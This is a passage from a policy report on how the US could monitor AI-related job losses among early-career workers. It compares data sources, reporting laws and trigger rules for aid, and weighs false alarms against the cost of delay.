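Despite these problems, the announcements can show where to look next. In Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, noted that insurers and makers of consumer products were now citing AI as a reason for job cuts, "not just technology companies". Insurers announced 5,711 cuts for all reasons in November, their highest monthly total on record. An agency could check within a few months whether hiring in insurance had also fallen.

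### Asking workers whether AI took their job

The sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned the polling company YouGov to survey 1,250 employed Americans about AI between July 30 and August 4, 2026, and described the results in Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026). About 3% said they had lost a job because of AI since 2023. About 6% said they had found a job that didn't exist before AI, and 9% believed that a promotion was related to AI.

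SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026), a blog post, applies the survey's 3 percent job-loss figure to the 163.2 million Americans in work, which gives 4.9 million people. Sampling error alone puts the range at 3.4 to 6.5 million. The 4.9 million estimate is about 23 times the 214,218 announced cuts that employers have attributed to AI since 2023.

Workers and employers may both be wrong about whether AI caused a job loss. Only about 38 people in the survey said they had lost a job to AI. If 1% of those who had not lost one said yes through haste or a mistaken guess, they would make up 12 of the 38. Another 3% to 4% of respondents were not sure, at least as many as said yes.

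The share of laid-off workers who blame AI also depends on how pollsters ask. Revell (2026), in *Workers who don't use AI more likely to be laid off*, reports that only 1% of laid-off workers in a Gallup survey named AI or automation as the primary reason. SmarterArticles describes a commercial survey of 1,000 laid-off workers in which 53% believed automation or AI had contributed to their layoff, but only 22% said their employer had confirmed it. A contributing cause is a much looser standard than a primary one, and the commercial survey may have attracted people with strong views about AI.

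Dixon notes that none of his respondents were jobless. The survey therefore missed anyone who lost a job to AI in 2024 and is still looking for another, as well as graduates who have never found one. Even if YouGov had included those graduates, they could truthfully have said that they had not lost a job to AI. For these reasons, the 6% and 3% figures don't show that AI has created twice as many jobs as it has destroyed.

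### The 1.5 million missing office jobs

*Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, the November 2026 report from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, estimates how many white-collar jobs the United States would have if employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. According to Irwin and Brown, the estimate is about 33.4 million jobs, while the actual number is about 31.9 million, a shortfall of 1.5 million.

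Former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded RAISE US, which tests programs to support workers as AI changes the economy. Its backers include the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic, Amazon and Bank of America, as Chalfant reported in *Raimondo launches AI project with backing of tech giants* (2026).

White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. So a little under half of the shortfall consists of jobs that existed in 2023 and have since disappeared. The other 800,000 are jobs that employers would have added if the old trend had continued, and their number depends entirely on how one draws the trend:

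shortfall = employment in 2019 × (1 + annual trend growth)^years since 2019 − actual employment.

The table uses the report's figure of 31.9 million for actual employment in 2026. The earlier figures are invented, but chosen so that the 2005–2019 trend gives the report's result. White-collar employment is 26.2 million in 2000, 25.9 million in 2005, 25.2 million in 2010 and 30.7 million in 2019.

| Base period | Trend growth per year | Path in 2026 | Shortfall |
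|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2019 | 0.8% | 32.5 million | 0.6 million |
| 2005–2019 | 1.2% | 33.4 million | 1.5 million |
| 2010–2019 | 2.2% | 35.8 million | 3.9 million |

The largest shortfall is about six times the smallest, although actual employment in 2026 is the same in every row. Starting in 2010, just after a deep recession, overstates normal growth because it counts the recovery as normal, while starting in 2000, at the end of a boom, understates it. The period from 2005 to 2019 is a reasonable compromise because it includes both a recession and a long expansion. But small errors in the growth rate accumulate over seven years, and if the assumed rate were 0.5% a year, there would be no shortfall.

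The path also assumes that the US labor force keeps growing at its old rate, but it shrank by about a million people in the year to November 2026.

Higher interest rates and the end of heavy pandemic hiring may have contributed to the shortfall, according to the report. Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026), which summarizes earlier research on finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services, also lists pandemic overhiring alongside automation. Job losses in these sectors started long before AI threatened to cause wider ones, according to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026).

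In this example, the economy had 32.6 million white-collar jobs in April 2023, about 0.6 million more than on the 1.2% path. The end of a hiring boom could explain the loss of those extra jobs, but that would only have returned employment to the path. Something else would have to explain why it fell 1.5 million below, unless the trend itself was too steep.

Irwin and Brown quote the report's explanation that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place". The payroll records support this for young people in exposed occupations, but a trend gap can't show it, because total employment would be just as far below trend if firms had hired normally and laid off 1.5 million more people.

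## What monitoring timely policy would need

The main study of how Chinese imports affected workers appeared almost twelve years after China joined the World Trade Organization, too late to help most of those workers. To act sooner on AI, a government would need figures that come out within weeks or months, separate workers by age and occupation, count hires as well as jobs, and show where employers use AI.

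### What the existing sources record

Beech reviewed the main federal sources for the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a research group, and concluded that they can't yet show whether AI is changing the labor market. These sources include the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS), in which BLS asks employers about hires, separations and openings, and the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), in which the Census Bureau asks businesses whether they use AI. The table compares these sources with other public and private data.

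| Source | Publication | Size | Age | Occupation | Hires | AI use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPS | Monthly, about 3 weeks after the survey week | 60,000 households | Yes | Yes | Inferred from repeat interviews | No |
| ACS | Yearly, about 9 months after the year ends | 3.5 million addresses | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| JOLTS | Monthly, about 5 weeks after the month ends | 7,000–8,000 responding businesses | No | No | Yes | No |
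| QWI | Quarterly, after 4–6 months | Nearly all employers | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Unemployment claims | Weekly totals | Everyone who files | In some states | In some states | No | No |
| BTOS | Every two weeks | About 1.2 million businesses | No | No | No | Yes or no |
| Online job advertisements | Daily | Most jobs posted online | No | Yes | No, openings only | Only if the text mentions it |
| Stanford–ADP dashboard | Monthly, after about 6 weeks | 4.6 million workers | Yes | Yes | In the records, but not on the dashboard | No |
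| Claude usage data | Every few months | One company's users | No | Estimated | No | Yes |

No source has all four kinds of information. The CPS comes closest among the timely sources, but it surveys only about 600 young workers a month in the most exposed quintile. The QWI cover nearly everyone, but they omit occupation and are published months later. No source that counts jobs or hires also records AI use.

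### The Stanford and ADP dashboard

The dashboard has by far the largest monthly sample of the sources that record both age and occupation. It follows about 25,000 firms that use ADP. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab publishes employment indexes for these firms by age, exposure quintile, gender and type of AI use. It also tracks four occupations: software developers, customer service representatives, stock clerks and home health aides.

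In the October 21, 2026 update, employment across all ages was still above its November 2022 level in every exposure quintile, though it had grown most slowly in the two most exposed. Among workers aged 22 to 25, the decline in exposed occupations had deepened. The lab also reported "muted evidence" of a similar pattern among workers up to age 34.

The table shows the dashboard's growth rates for workers aged 22 to 25, with the gaps calculated by subtraction.

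| | Per year since November 2022 | Past year |
|---|---|---|
| Women, most exposed quintile | −4.5% | −5.4% |
| Women, least exposed quintile | +1.3% | −3.6% |
| Gap for women (points) | −5.8 | −1.8 |
| Men, most exposed quintile | −2.5% | −3.1% |
| Men, least exposed quintile | +2.7% | +1.1% |
| Gap for men (points) | −5.2 | −4.2 |

Employment in the most exposed occupations fell faster in the past year than over the whole period. But the gap between the most and least exposed occupations widened more slowly, especially among women, because employment in the least exposed occupations also weakened. An agency that tracked only the gap might conclude that the problem was easing, even though young women were losing jobs in both groups. If it tracked only the most exposed occupations, it might blame AI for a decline that had spread to jobs AI can hardly do. The least exposed quintile has 6.4%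 of the workers in the sample, so a few large employers could account for much of its change in a single year.

The dashboard has other limits as a basis for policy. It includes only firms with ADP records for the past five years, and the list of firms changes every month, so two updates can give different figures for the same month. It also lacks data on hires and separations, so it can't show whether a fall in employment comes from layoffs or weak recruitment.

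ADP also supplies the data voluntarily. A government that tied benefits to the index would depend on a company that could stop sharing it, and on records that no public auditor can inspect. The lab describes the dashboard as a complement to nationally representative data and plans to expand and reweight the sample.

### Occupation codes in wage filings

We think the most useful improvement would be to add each worker's occupation to the wage records that employers already file every quarter with state unemployment insurance systems. These systems cover about 98.5% of civilian wage and salary jobs, according to America First Policy Institute's *State Model Policy*, and about half the states already collect some extra details, though unevenly.

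With occupation codes, economists could distinguish a cut in AI-exposed jobs from a slump across a whole industry, which they can't do with the QWI. They could also track small occupations in which the CPS surveys few workers.

*The case for enhanced wage records* (Evermore and Raderman, 2026) draws on interviews with officials about how collecting occupation codes works. Alaska has collected them since the 1980s, originally to help train residents for better-paid work in oil and gas. The most common problem in states that collect the codes is that some employers put everyone under one code. If a hospital lists its whole staff as doctors, a cut in billing clerks looks like a cut in doctors. Some states are considering asking for job titles instead, which software could convert into codes.

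The change would take up some of employers' time, and state agencies would need money to check the filings and correct mistakes. Federal funding to run these agencies has fallen by about a third since the mid-2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Companies that operate in many states object to filing different forms in each. Brookings' *States are innovating on labor market data. The feds could, too* therefore recommends common federal standards and stable funding.

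The idea has support across the political spectrum, but no national requirement exists. A House appropriations draft for fiscal 2027 recommends that the Labor Department develop common standards, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* (2026). Even if every state took part, the records would arrive months late and would not show who uses AI.

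### Larger surveys and new questions

A larger CPS would detect displacement much sooner, but it would be expensive. The margin of error on the number of young workers in the most exposed quintile is about 8%. The margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it to 4% would take four times as many households, or 240,000, and roughly quadruple interviewing costs. It would be cheaper to add only households that include someone in their early twenties.

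The Foundation for American Innovation proposes adding three questions to the existing survey: whether people used generative AI for work in the past month, how often, and whether their employer provided it. The same interview already covers jobs, hours and pay, so economists could compare AI users with other workers directly. But the new questions would miss graduates who have never found a job, because they have no AI use at work to report.

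In March 2026, nine senators led by Mark Warner and Josh Hawley asked the statistical agencies to add questions about AI to the CPS and to use JOLTS to collect the occupations and pay of people who are hired or leave (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). The Congressional Research Service notes that occupation questions in JOLTS would track hiring by type of job faster than the annual occupational survey does. The Foundation for American Innovation considers JOLTS the wrong survey for this because only 7,000 to 8,000 businesses complete it each month, and fewer might respond if the form became much longer.

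The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Authorization and Transparency Act* (2026), or AI DATA Act, would create a survey with monthly figures on openings, hires and separations by industry, occupation and area. The bill, by Senators Mark Kelly, Jim Banks and Todd Young, does not call for figures by age, so the survey could show that firms hired fewer accountants but not that the drop was among 23-year-olds. The bill authorizes "such sums as may be necessary" and does not estimate the cost.

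### Linking AI use to employment records

The Census Bureau already has BTOS, which identifies firms that use AI, and wage records, which show whom those firms hire, but Beech notes that it has not linked the two. If it did, economists could compare two similar insurers, only one of which began using AI in 2025, to see how many 22-year-olds each hired before and after.

Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center, a research group at George Mason University, asked for this link at a Senate hearing in July 2026, as reported in Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026). Employers wouldn't have to fill in another form, so the link should mainly require staff time and protection for confidential records.

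The result would resemble the Danish comparison of workplaces, but cover far more employers and continue over time. It would have the same problem that firms choose whether to adopt AI. A yes-or-no question about AI use would also not distinguish a firm with one chatbot subscription from one that has handed most of its claims processing to AI agents.

The AI DATA Act would add questions about AI and hiring to BTOS, with results published quarterly. But it would have the Labor and Commerce departments combine only the industry-level results with other labor data, so they could compare insurance with construction but couldn't compare individual insurers.

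### Data from payroll and AI companies

Companies have the most current data on AI use and hiring. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Understanding AI's Labor Market Impacts* recommends that the Labor Department negotiate access to anonymized usage data from AI developers and to employment data from firms such as ADP, LinkedIn, Revelio and Indeed. Under this proposal, researchers would be able to link the two kinds of data by occupation.

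The government has started by getting data from technology companies. Acting Labor Secretary Keith Sonderling said in August 2026 that OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon were among the firms that had agreed to share data, according to Axios' *Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data* (2026). "The government does not have the data," he said. The department has promised to publish the findings. Figures on how businesses use AI would fill the last column of the table but would not show whether those businesses hired fewer people.

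AI developers also have an interest in the results. They might prefer measures that make their products look helpful to workers, and could change their definitions from one release to the next. The government could reduce both risks by setting common definitions before any data arrive. Economist Alex Imas of the University of Chicago has called for a "Manhattan Project" to collect economic data in real time, as Yank-Jacobs reports, but the agreements so far are much more modest.

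### Laws on reporting AI job losses

Several legislatures have chosen to ask employers directly about jobs lost to AI. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) describes new rules in three states and bills in Congress. The table also includes the other main bills on data.

| Measure | What employers or agencies must report | Status |
|---|---|---|
| New York layoff notices | Whether technology such as AI is a reason for a mass layoff | In force since 2025 |
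| Connecticut Public Act 26-15 | Whether a mass layoff is connected to AI or other technology | In force since October 2026 |
| California SB 951 | Mass layoffs caused by AI, with quarterly state summaries | Signed in September 2026, begins July 2027 |
| New York AI Labor Information Act | Yearly company reports on AI's effects on staffing | Passed in June 2026, unsigned on September 4 |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Quarterly reports from major companies and federal agencies | Bill, Senate 2025 and House 2026 |
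| AI Workforce PREPARE Act | AI questions in federal surveys, and AI's role in mass layoffs | Bill, Senate 2025, hearing in July 2026 |
| AI DATA Act | Monthly hires and separations by occupation | Bill, Senate 2026 |

In the first year after New York added its question, no employer cited AI in a layoff notice. Yet US employers publicly attributed more than 140,000 announced job cuts to AI in the first eleven months of 2026. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer whom Giella interviewed, blames the lack of clear guidance on which layoffs count and whether employers have to answer.

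The second New York bill would cover much more. According to a Taiwanese news report, *紐約州兩項AI法案將生效 企業恐面臨生成式AI與勞工報告新規* (林, 2026), companies that are publicly traded or have more than 50 employees would have to describe layoffs, shorter hours, new hires and unfilled positions resulting from AI. Companies that fail to report would have 90 days to correct the problem, after which they could be fined up to $500 a day. In early September, lawmakers were still urging Governor Kathy Hochul to sign the bill (*New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation*, 2026).

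The question about unfilled positions improves on layoff notices, which don't cover jobs that employers never fill. But reports are due only once a year, by March 1, so a firm that stopped hiring juniors in January 2027 might not report it until March 2028. The employer would also have to decide whether AI was the reason, and employers' explanations for layoffs are already unreliable.

*How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts*, a policy brief from the AI governance research group GovAI, also questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI. Kertai (2026), in *Getting AI’s Workforce Impact Right Starts With Better Data*, opposes new reporting requirements and would expand existing surveys instead. We think expanding surveys is the better approach for early warning, because an agency can count hires without asking anyone to explain them.

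### Bodies that would do the monitoring

Someone also has to bring the data together and decide when a change matters. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan directed the Labor Department to set up an AI Workforce Research Hub for this purpose. GovAI's *Understanding AI's Labor Market Impacts* proposed ways for it to collect data and produce frequent analyses. In August 2026, Beech still described the Hub as a plan. The PREPARE Act would require the department to create it, so a later administration could not simply drop it.

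Other countries start from different positions. In January 2026, Britain's government announced an AI and the Future of Work Unit to monitor AI's effects on jobs. Norway needs less new data because employers' monthly reports already include each worker's occupation.

Two American groups outside government are also working on recommendations. Gina Raimondo and former House Speaker Paul Ryan chair the Commission on AI and the Future of the American Workforce, which plans to publish policy playbooks for several possible AI futures. A task force run by Nvidia and the Special Competitive Studies Project made 19 recommendations in December 2026, including some on labor data, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. AI Task Force Urges Action* (2026). The task force said government and others should ideally design or carry them out within 12 to 24 months.

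### How an indicator could trigger help

Some policies take effect automatically when a number crosses a threshold, which saves months of debate. Economist Claudia Sahm proposed such a rule in 2019 for sending payments to households early in a recession:

Sahm indicator = average unemployment rate over the latest three months − lowest such average in the previous 12 months.

The Sahm rule signals a recession when its reading is 0.5 percentage points or more. It works well for recessions because unemployment usually climbs quickly once one begins. But the rule can misfire, as it did in July 2024, when the economy was still growing.

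The Sahm rule would miss gradual displacement. In the earlier example, 400,000 jobs disappear over two years in an invented labor force of 100 million. Even if everyone affected kept looking for work, the unemployment rate would rise by only about 0.2 percentage points in any 12 months, less than half the threshold. In the actual US labor force of about 170 million, the same loss would add about 0.1 points a year.

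Extended unemployment benefits have a similar limitation. Federal law adds up to 13 weeks when the share of a state's insured workers claiming benefits reaches 5% and is at least 20% higher than in the same weeks of the previous two years. States can also choose a trigger based on the total unemployment rate, which must reach at least 6.5%.

A bill that Senator Ron Wyden introduced in October 2026 as protection against AI job losses also relies on the overall unemployment rate. Benefits could last 52 weeks once the rate reached 8.5% (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). Reaching that level from November's 4.0% would take more than seven million additional unemployed people. The bill would also cover more kinds of workers, and it could matter a great deal if office work collapsed generally. But the losses that payroll records suggest so far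 would not trigger its extended benefits.

A trigger for early-career displacement would have to use figures for the affected group. One candidate is the number of 22- to 24-year-olds hired in exposed industries, which the QWI already provide. The comparison period matters as much as the indicator. Suppose a program starts when hiring is at least 10% below its usual level, and firms permanently cut their hiring of young workers from 200 a quarter to 176.

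| Year | Hires per quarter | Compared with the average of the previous two years | Compared with a fixed base of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 176 | −12% | −12% |
| 2 | 176 | −6% | −12% |
| 3 | 176 | 0% | −12% |

If hiring were compared with a moving base, help would end after a year, even though hiring had not recovered and employment was still falling. Extended unemployment benefits had this problem after the 2008–2009 recession. Unemployment stayed high for so long that it no longer counted as an increase, and in 2010 Congress let states look back three years instead of two. A fixed base avoids this problem but goes out of date as the population changes, so the indicator should probably be hires per 1,000 people of that age.

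How soon a fall in hiring can be confirmed depends on the data source. If firms cut hiring on January 1 and the rule requires two quarters of weak hiring, the Quarterly Workforce Indicators (QWI) would confirm the fall between the end of October and the end of December. Payroll records with a six-week lag could confirm it by mid-August. Either would be much faster than waiting for the national unemployment rate to move.

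### What Trade Adjustment Assistance teaches

Trade Adjustment Assistance, the main US program for workers who lost their jobs to imports, required proof of the cause in every case. A group of workers, their union, their employer or a state official had to petition the Labor Department. Investigators then asked the employer, and often its customers, whether imports had contributed importantly to the layoffs. Each member of the group could apply for retraining and extra income support only after the department had certified the group.

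This kept money from people who had lost their jobs for other reasons, but it left most of the affected people without help. In areas hurt by Chinese imports, the program provided less than 1% of the extra government transfers. Shops and builders that lost business when a factory closed could rarely show a direct link to imports. Congress let the department's authority to certify new groups lapse in July 2022.

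Proving that AI caused a job loss would be even harder than proving that imports did. Imports pass through customs, and a furniture maker's former customer can confirm that it switched to a Chinese supplier. When a bank hires 15 analysts instead of 30, there may be no record of the reason. The 15 people it would otherwise have hired have no former employer to name in a petition, and they don't know who the others are.

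The alternative is to help everyone in an affected group, such as all first-time job seekers in a region, while the indicator is above its threshold. This is much faster, but some of the money would go to people AI hasn't harmed. The government would also start the program by mistake if the indicator gave a false signal.

### The false-alarm problem

Suppose an agency tracks 20 groups, such as young accountants in the Midwest, and tests each for a decline at the 5% level. If nothing has happened to any group, each test still has a 5% chance of finding a decline. If the groups are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

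1 − 0.95²⁰ = 1 − 0.36 = 64%.

If the agency also repeats the tests every month, it will almost certainly get at least one false positive within a year. A newspaper could then report a crisis among Midwestern accountants when the result was due to chance.

Agencies can reduce the risk of false alarms by deciding in advance which groups to test. If they test only workers aged 22 to 25 in the two quintiles most exposed to AI, the false-alarm rate stays at 5%. Publishing the groups, formula and threshold beforehand would also make it harder to choose a result for political reasons. Political interference is a realistic concern. Axios reports that President Trump dismissed BLS commissioner Erika McEntarfer in 2025 and accused her, without evidence, of rigging the data.

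But if the agency tests only the group where it expects displacement, it would miss displacement elsewhere. To keep watching all 20 groups, it could use a stricter standard for each or require a decline in two separate quarters. The table assumes that the groups and quarters are independent, and that a real loss is three times the standard error.

| Rule for each of 20 groups | Chance of any false alarm | Chance of detecting a real loss |
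|---|---|---|
| One quarter, 5% level | 64% | 91% |
| One quarter, 0.25% level | 5% | 58% |
| Two quarters in a row, 5% level each | 5% | 83% |

The two-quarter rule detects many more real losses than the stricter single test, but it takes three months longer. It would also guard against sampling error less well than the table suggests, because consecutive quarters share many of the same workers and firms, so an error in one quarter could easily carry over into the next.

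A third option is to require agreement between sources. Two independent sources, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, would both give a false alarm only 0.25% of the time. Between 2022 and 2024, the ADP records showed a clear gap for young US workers in all sectors together, but the ACS did not, so this rule would not have triggered an alarm. In professional, information and financial services, both sources showed a large gap, and an agency could reasonably have issued a warning for those industries alone.

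Such a rule can be applied only after its slowest data source is published. The ACS figures for 2024 came out in September 2025, so the agency would do better to pair payroll records with the QWI and use the ACS as a later check.

Agreement between sources also can't identify the cause. If higher interest rates reduced hiring at banks, payroll and government records would both show it. Young workers in industries exposed to AI fell behind about as much in the 2001 and 2008–2009 recessions as they have recently. A trigger based on that gap would have gone off both times, long before ChatGPT, when young people did need work but AI wasn't the cause.

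### Acting before the cause is known

The strength of evidence that a government needs depends on what it plans to do. Suppose a program of paid work experience costs $5,000 per participant and is worth $20,000 to someone whom AI has shut out of a career, but only $2,000 to anyone else. If p is the share of participants whom AI has shut out, the program breaks even when

20,000 × p + 2,000 × (1 − p) = 5,000, so p = 1/6.

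The government should go ahead with the program if it expects at least one participant in six to be a displaced worker, which is a much lower standard than 95% confidence that AI caused the gap. But if the program were worth only $6,000 to a displaced worker, the break-even share would rise to three quarters. So the decision may depend more on how well the program works than on the dispute about what caused the gap.

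Delay can be harmful because the effects of job loss may last. Many American workers who lost factory jobs to Chinese competition never regained their earnings, even where employment recovered. Firms may also cut junior hiring more than is good for society, since competitors can hire away the beginners they train. Justin Heck of Opportunity@Work, a group that promotes hiring based on skills, warned at the July hearing that companies could be dismantling the pipeline that produces their future managers.

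Some people who doubt that a large shock is under way still favor early action. McEntarfer, who co-wrote the SIEPR brief that found little effect on total employment, welcomed the policies in Senator Kelly's bill, which would tax technology companies to pay for training and a stronger safety net (Office of Sen. Mark Kelly, *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act*, 2026). Rachel Lipson similarly argues for helping early-career workers even if the AI shock turns out to be limited, according to Fain's *No-Regrets Bets* (2026).

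The best argument for waiting is that the right remedy depends on the cause. If remote work has made beginners harder to train, a subsidy for supervised, in-person jobs could help, while a course in using AI would do little. If high interest rates are responsible, hiring should recover as they fall, and a permanent program would be a waste. If AI has taken over the junior work, paying firms to keep the old jobs might only delay young people's learning of other skills. GovAI warns that the government could misallocate resources if it overreacts, but could leave workers without support if it prepares too little.

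These arguments are a stronger reason to delay some policies than others. A government could extend job-search help and temporary, subsidized first jobs as soon as two sources showed a persistent fall in hiring, because those measures help workers whichever of the proposed causes is responsible and are easy to stop. It should ask for evidence from linked adoption and employment records before it taxes AI use or redesigns professional training around AI. It would also need to prepare the early measures in advance, because if Congress started drafting a program only after the fall was detected, it could easily lose more time than faster statistics had saved.
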